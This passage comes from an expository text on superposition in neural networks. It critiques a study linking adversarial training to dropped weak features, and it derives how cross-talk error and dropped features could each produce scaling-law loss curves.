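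The number of effective features also does not measure overlap. In a wide layer, new features can use spare perpendicular directions without interfering, and an SAE can raise the count by splitting one feature into several entries, without any change in the network. The finding that networks can become more robust while gaining effective features is therefore evidence against a simple link between feature count and vulnerability, but weaker evidence against the claim that attackers exploit particular overlaps. Gorton and Lewis found that networks with the same overall amount of superposition could differ in robustness, and suspected that the pattern of overlaps was responsible.

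Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that are easiest to attack. The test used 100 features in 20 dimensions, with 30 strong features multiplied by 6 and 70 weak ones multiplied by 0.2. At four densities between 0.1 and 0.22, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two lowest densities, ordinary training kept all 100.

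The set-up makes this result likely. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, whose length is nearly 1 at a density of 0.1. A weak feature's value is never above 0.2, so an attack can easily erase a weak feature or create a false one. Elimadi also chose the range of densities in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. The experiment supports the claim that robustness can reduce superposition by causing networks to drop features, but not that this explanation extends to networks that gain features.

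### Does the loss fall because overlaps shrink?

Larger networks usually have a lower loss, and *scaling laws* describe how the loss falls as they grow. Shi and colleagues list Liu and others (2025) as having proposed superposition as an explanation for these laws. The connection comes from squared overlaps, which average $1/m$ for random directions. If a layer stores a fixed number of features at full strength, with independent values of variance $\sigma^2$, the cross-talk on each tied reading has an average variance of

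$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d-1}{m}.$$

Doubling the number of dimensions therefore halves the squared error from cross-talk. With one active feature, a ReLU without a bias removes the negative readings but doesn't change this rate. If that feature has value 1, the remaining squared error averages $1/(2m)$ for each absent feature.

How fast the error falls as $m$ grows depends on the readout. The best linear readout shrinks its estimates, and its error is $\sigma^2(d-m)$, which hardly changes with $m$ when $m$ is much smaller than $d$. With 16,384 features, going from 768 to 1,536 dimensions lowers that error by only 5%. With a ReLU and a fixed negative bias, the error falls faster than $1/m$ when one feature is active, because fewer overlaps exceed the threshold as $m$ grows.

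A loss proportional to $1/m$ can also occur with no overlap at all. Suppose that a network stores the $m$ most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the rest, and that dropping the $i$th most important feature adds $i^{-a}$ to the loss, with $a > 1$. For a very long list of features, the total loss is roughly

$$\sum_{i>m} i^{-a} \approx \frac{m^{1-a}}{a-1}.$$

This falls as $1/m$ when $a = 2$ and as $1/\sqrt m$ when $a = 1.5$. Here the rate depends on how quickly the features become less important, whereas the cross-talk calculation gives $1/m$ for any set of equally variable, independent features that the network stores in full.

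A language model whose loss falls as $1/m$ is therefore consistent with superposition, but the curve alone doesn't rule out dropped features. Measuring the overlaps as well would help, and for a language model's output layer this doesn't require an SAE, because the weights include a direction for every token. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so these directions must overlap. If they behaved like random directions, their typical overlap would be about 0.016. However, the tokens are only the model's possible outputs, and their overlaps may differ from those of features in earlier layers.
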